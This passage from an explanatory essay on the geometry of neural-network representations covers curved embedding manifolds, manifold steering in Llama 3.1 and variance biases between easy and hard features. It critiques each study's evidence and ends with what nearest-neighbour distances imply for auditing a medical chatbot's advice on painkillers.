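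Since $g(0)=1$, the squared straight-line distance between the vectors for two nearby values, $2-2\cos$, is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. A short step of length $d$ therefore becomes a step of length about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$, and adding up many short steps gives the theorem. For dates spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, the factor is $2\pi/365$, so a whole year has length $2\pi$, the circle's circumference.

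When embeddings lie along a curve, the cosine similarity between two of them is a poor guide to the distance along the curve, unless they are close together on it. Similarly, coiling a rope brings its ends together without changing its length.

The theorem does not help with "robin" and "bird". Modell and colleagues allow a feature to be a set of separate values, such as the concepts in a hierarchy, but no continuous path connects those values, so there are no path lengths to compare.

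They tested the idea on three sets of vectors. To estimate distance along a curve, they joined each vector to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes through the resulting network. For dates in an OpenAI text encoder, the lengths of these routes correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted around the year. The cosines didn't follow the calendar at large distances, which the assumption allows. For colours in the same encoder, they call the match with the colour wheel only weakly plausible.

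The third test used years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, but distances along it didn't match the number of years between them. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, counting back from the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. That seems a reasonable way to represent the past in text from 2019, but they chose the scale after the plain one had failed, so the 0.99 needs checking on another model.

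These tests don't change any hidden states, so they can show only what structure those states contain. They also depend on simplifying the vectors first. For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues kept only the few directions with the most variance, and they say the discarded directions often contain clear structure too. A single false link between two distant parts of a curve can also make the routes badly wrong.

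Straight-line distance works well for some quantities. The study of robot-control models finds that a model called MolmoBot represents the gripper's position in three nearly flat dimensions, where straight movements stay nearly straight. But it represents the gripper's distance from its target, a single number, along two nearly perpendicular directions, a fine one for distances under 15 cm and a coarse one for longer distances. As the gripper approaches the target, the values along these two directions trace an L.

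### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, test whether a model's outputs follow the curve through its hidden states. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". For each correct answer, they averaged the hidden states at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They also averaged the probabilities the model gave to each day and fitted a second curve through those. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

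Before any intervention, they compared distances between hidden states with distances along the output curve:

| Task | Correlation for distance along the hidden-state curve | Correlation for straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Random vectors could produce much the same contrast between distance along the path and straight-line distance. For example, 91 random vectors with 64 coordinates of variance 1, one for each age from 10 to 100, could be joined in order. Each step would have a length of about 11, so the distance along the path would grow in proportion to the difference in age. The same would be true of a second random path, so the two sets of path lengths would have a correlation close to 1. The straight-line distances would all be about 11 and almost uncorrelated with either set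 of path lengths. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the points, so a correlation of 0.999 is not strong evidence.

Distance along the output curve can also be larger than the difference between two outputs. Suppose the model gives the correct day a probability of 0.8 and each neighbouring day 0.1. On the scale that Wurgaft and colleagues use, where 1 means no overlap, the output for Monday differs from the output for Tuesday by 0.66, from Wednesday's by 0.95 and from Thursday's by 1. The distances along the curve, found by adding up the one-day steps, are 0.66, 1.32 and 1.98. The differences in output level off, so a straight-line distance that levels off in the same way would match them better than distance along the curve does.

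The paper's most striking correlations, 0.99 for distance along the curve and 0.06 for straight-line distance, come from a small network that predicts video frames, not from a language model. The frames show the Mountain Car task, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The second correlation is low because the curve nearly closes. The network gives similar vectors to pictures of the car at the left wall and at the goal, at opposite ends of the track. For this comparison, Wurgaft and colleagues also calculated "behaviour" from the distances between a vector and points on the fitted curve, rather than from the network's predicted frames. The figures therefore compare one description of the vectors with another, and they don't show that the network's output is unrelated to straight-line distance.

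The interventions are better evidence. In Llama, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last token with 50 points along either a curve or a straight line between two averages, such as those for Tuesday and Friday. Along the curve, the probability moved from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't adjacent, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any single answer of the correct type. Averaged over the four tasks, outputs along the straight line were 2.8 times as far from the curve of normal outputs as those along the curved path.

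This follows partly from how the curve is constructed. It passes exactly through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, so we would expect the model to name those days on the way. Steering along the curve also changes only 64 directions in the prompt's hidden state, while steering in a straight line replaces the whole state. That could make the straight line's outputs less natural for reasons unrelated to curvature.

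A reverse experiment avoids some of these problems. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path through normal outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The search could have settled on any hidden states that gave the right outputs, but the path it found bent towards the curve. On a score where 1 means lying exactly on the curve, the resulting paths averaged 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for straight lines.

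For these tasks, a model's output depends on where its hidden state lies relative to the curve. The tasks are favourable to this result because the answer is always one of the values on the curve and layer 28 is close to the output. Wurgaft and colleagues say that the same has yet to be tested for more abstract concepts.

The results are also a reason to be careful with averages. The midpoint between the hidden states for Tuesday and Friday may not affect the model's behaviour as a day in between would. Similarly, the mean of the hidden states for "robin" and "penguin" may be close to both without having the same effect as the hidden state for "bird". A researcher who represents a category by the mean of its members could check this by putting the mean into the model in place of the hidden state for the category's name.

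### Small differences that decide the output

Even without curves, some differences can dominate a distance though they matter no more to the output than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), using a small network that receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives two answers. The easy answer is a copy of one input, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd or even. After training, the network got both right on every new example.

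Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounts for more than 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one for about 5%, though the network needs both equally.

A short calculation turns these shares into distances. Suppose a feature has two equally common values and accounts for a share $s$ of the total variance $V$, and the rest of the vector doesn't depend on it. The squared distance between two random inputs then averages $2(1-s)V$ if they share the feature's value and $2(1+s)V$ if they don't. Taking the square root of the ratio gives

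$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{1-s}} .$$

With $s=0.5$, inputs that differ in the easy feature are 1.73 times as far apart as inputs that share it. With $s=0.05$, inputs that differ in the hard feature are only 1.05 times as far apart as inputs that share it. A list of nearest neighbours would therefore show clear groups for the easy feature and almost none for the hard one. The output layer can still use the hard feature, because it can give the small difference a large weight.

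Part of the imbalance arises because the network learns the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but didn't disappear. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, each with different intermediate steps, so the feature's variance is spread over more directions. The imbalance disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs.

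A linear readout could also recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the same layer of an untrained network. The distances that stand out most may therefore partly reflect the inputs and the network's design rather than training, as with the untrained image encoder that agreed with people.

The bias also affects comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis, a network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Similar biases appear in transformers, where features that come earlier in the model's output also take up more variance. But some combinations of network design, training method and task weaken or even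 reverse the effect.

An extreme case in the 2025 paper is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while they stay encrypted. Numbers that are close before encryption look unrelated afterwards, yet the result of the calculation is correct once decrypted. Trained networks presumably don't scramble distances nearly as much, but the example shows that a system can compute with similarities that its visible distances don't show.

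### What an auditor can infer from neighbours

None of these studies tested an audit, so I can only infer what they mean for one. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice about painkillers. The vectors for "ibuprofen" and "paracetamol" are close, so the auditor tests the chatbot on paracetamol and assumes that its answers about ibuprofen will be similar. That may be right for most questions, but ibuprofen can be dangerous for someone with a stomach ulcer, for whom paracetamol is usually safer. A good chatbot has to distinguish the two drugs on this point, yet the difference may account for a tiny share of the distance between their vectors. The auditor can't tell from the closeness of the vectors whether the chatbot does so.

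A list of neighbours is still useful for deciding what to ask. The auditor can ask the same questions about both drugs, compare the answers, and repeat this with random pairs of drugs. If neighbours get the same answer 90% of the time and random pairs do 88% of the time, closeness barely helps predict whether the answers will match. It helps much more if random pairs match only 40% of the time. Even then, the auditor should separately test any question where a wrong answer would do harm.

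An auditor who can change the chatbot's hidden states can copy parts of the hidden state for "ibuprofen" into a prompt about paracetamol and check which parts change the advice. An auditor without that access may have to use another company's text encoder to find neighbours. Those distances are weaker evidence than the chatbot's own, because they come from a different model. Even the chatbot's own distances can change under a reparametrisation that leaves all its answers the same.

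The model may also treat two items alike when they aren't neighbours. A chatbot might give the same bad advice about ibuprofen and a herbal tea because both prompts mention a headache, even if the two vectors are far apart. To find such cases, the auditor has to test items far from "ibuprofen" on the list.
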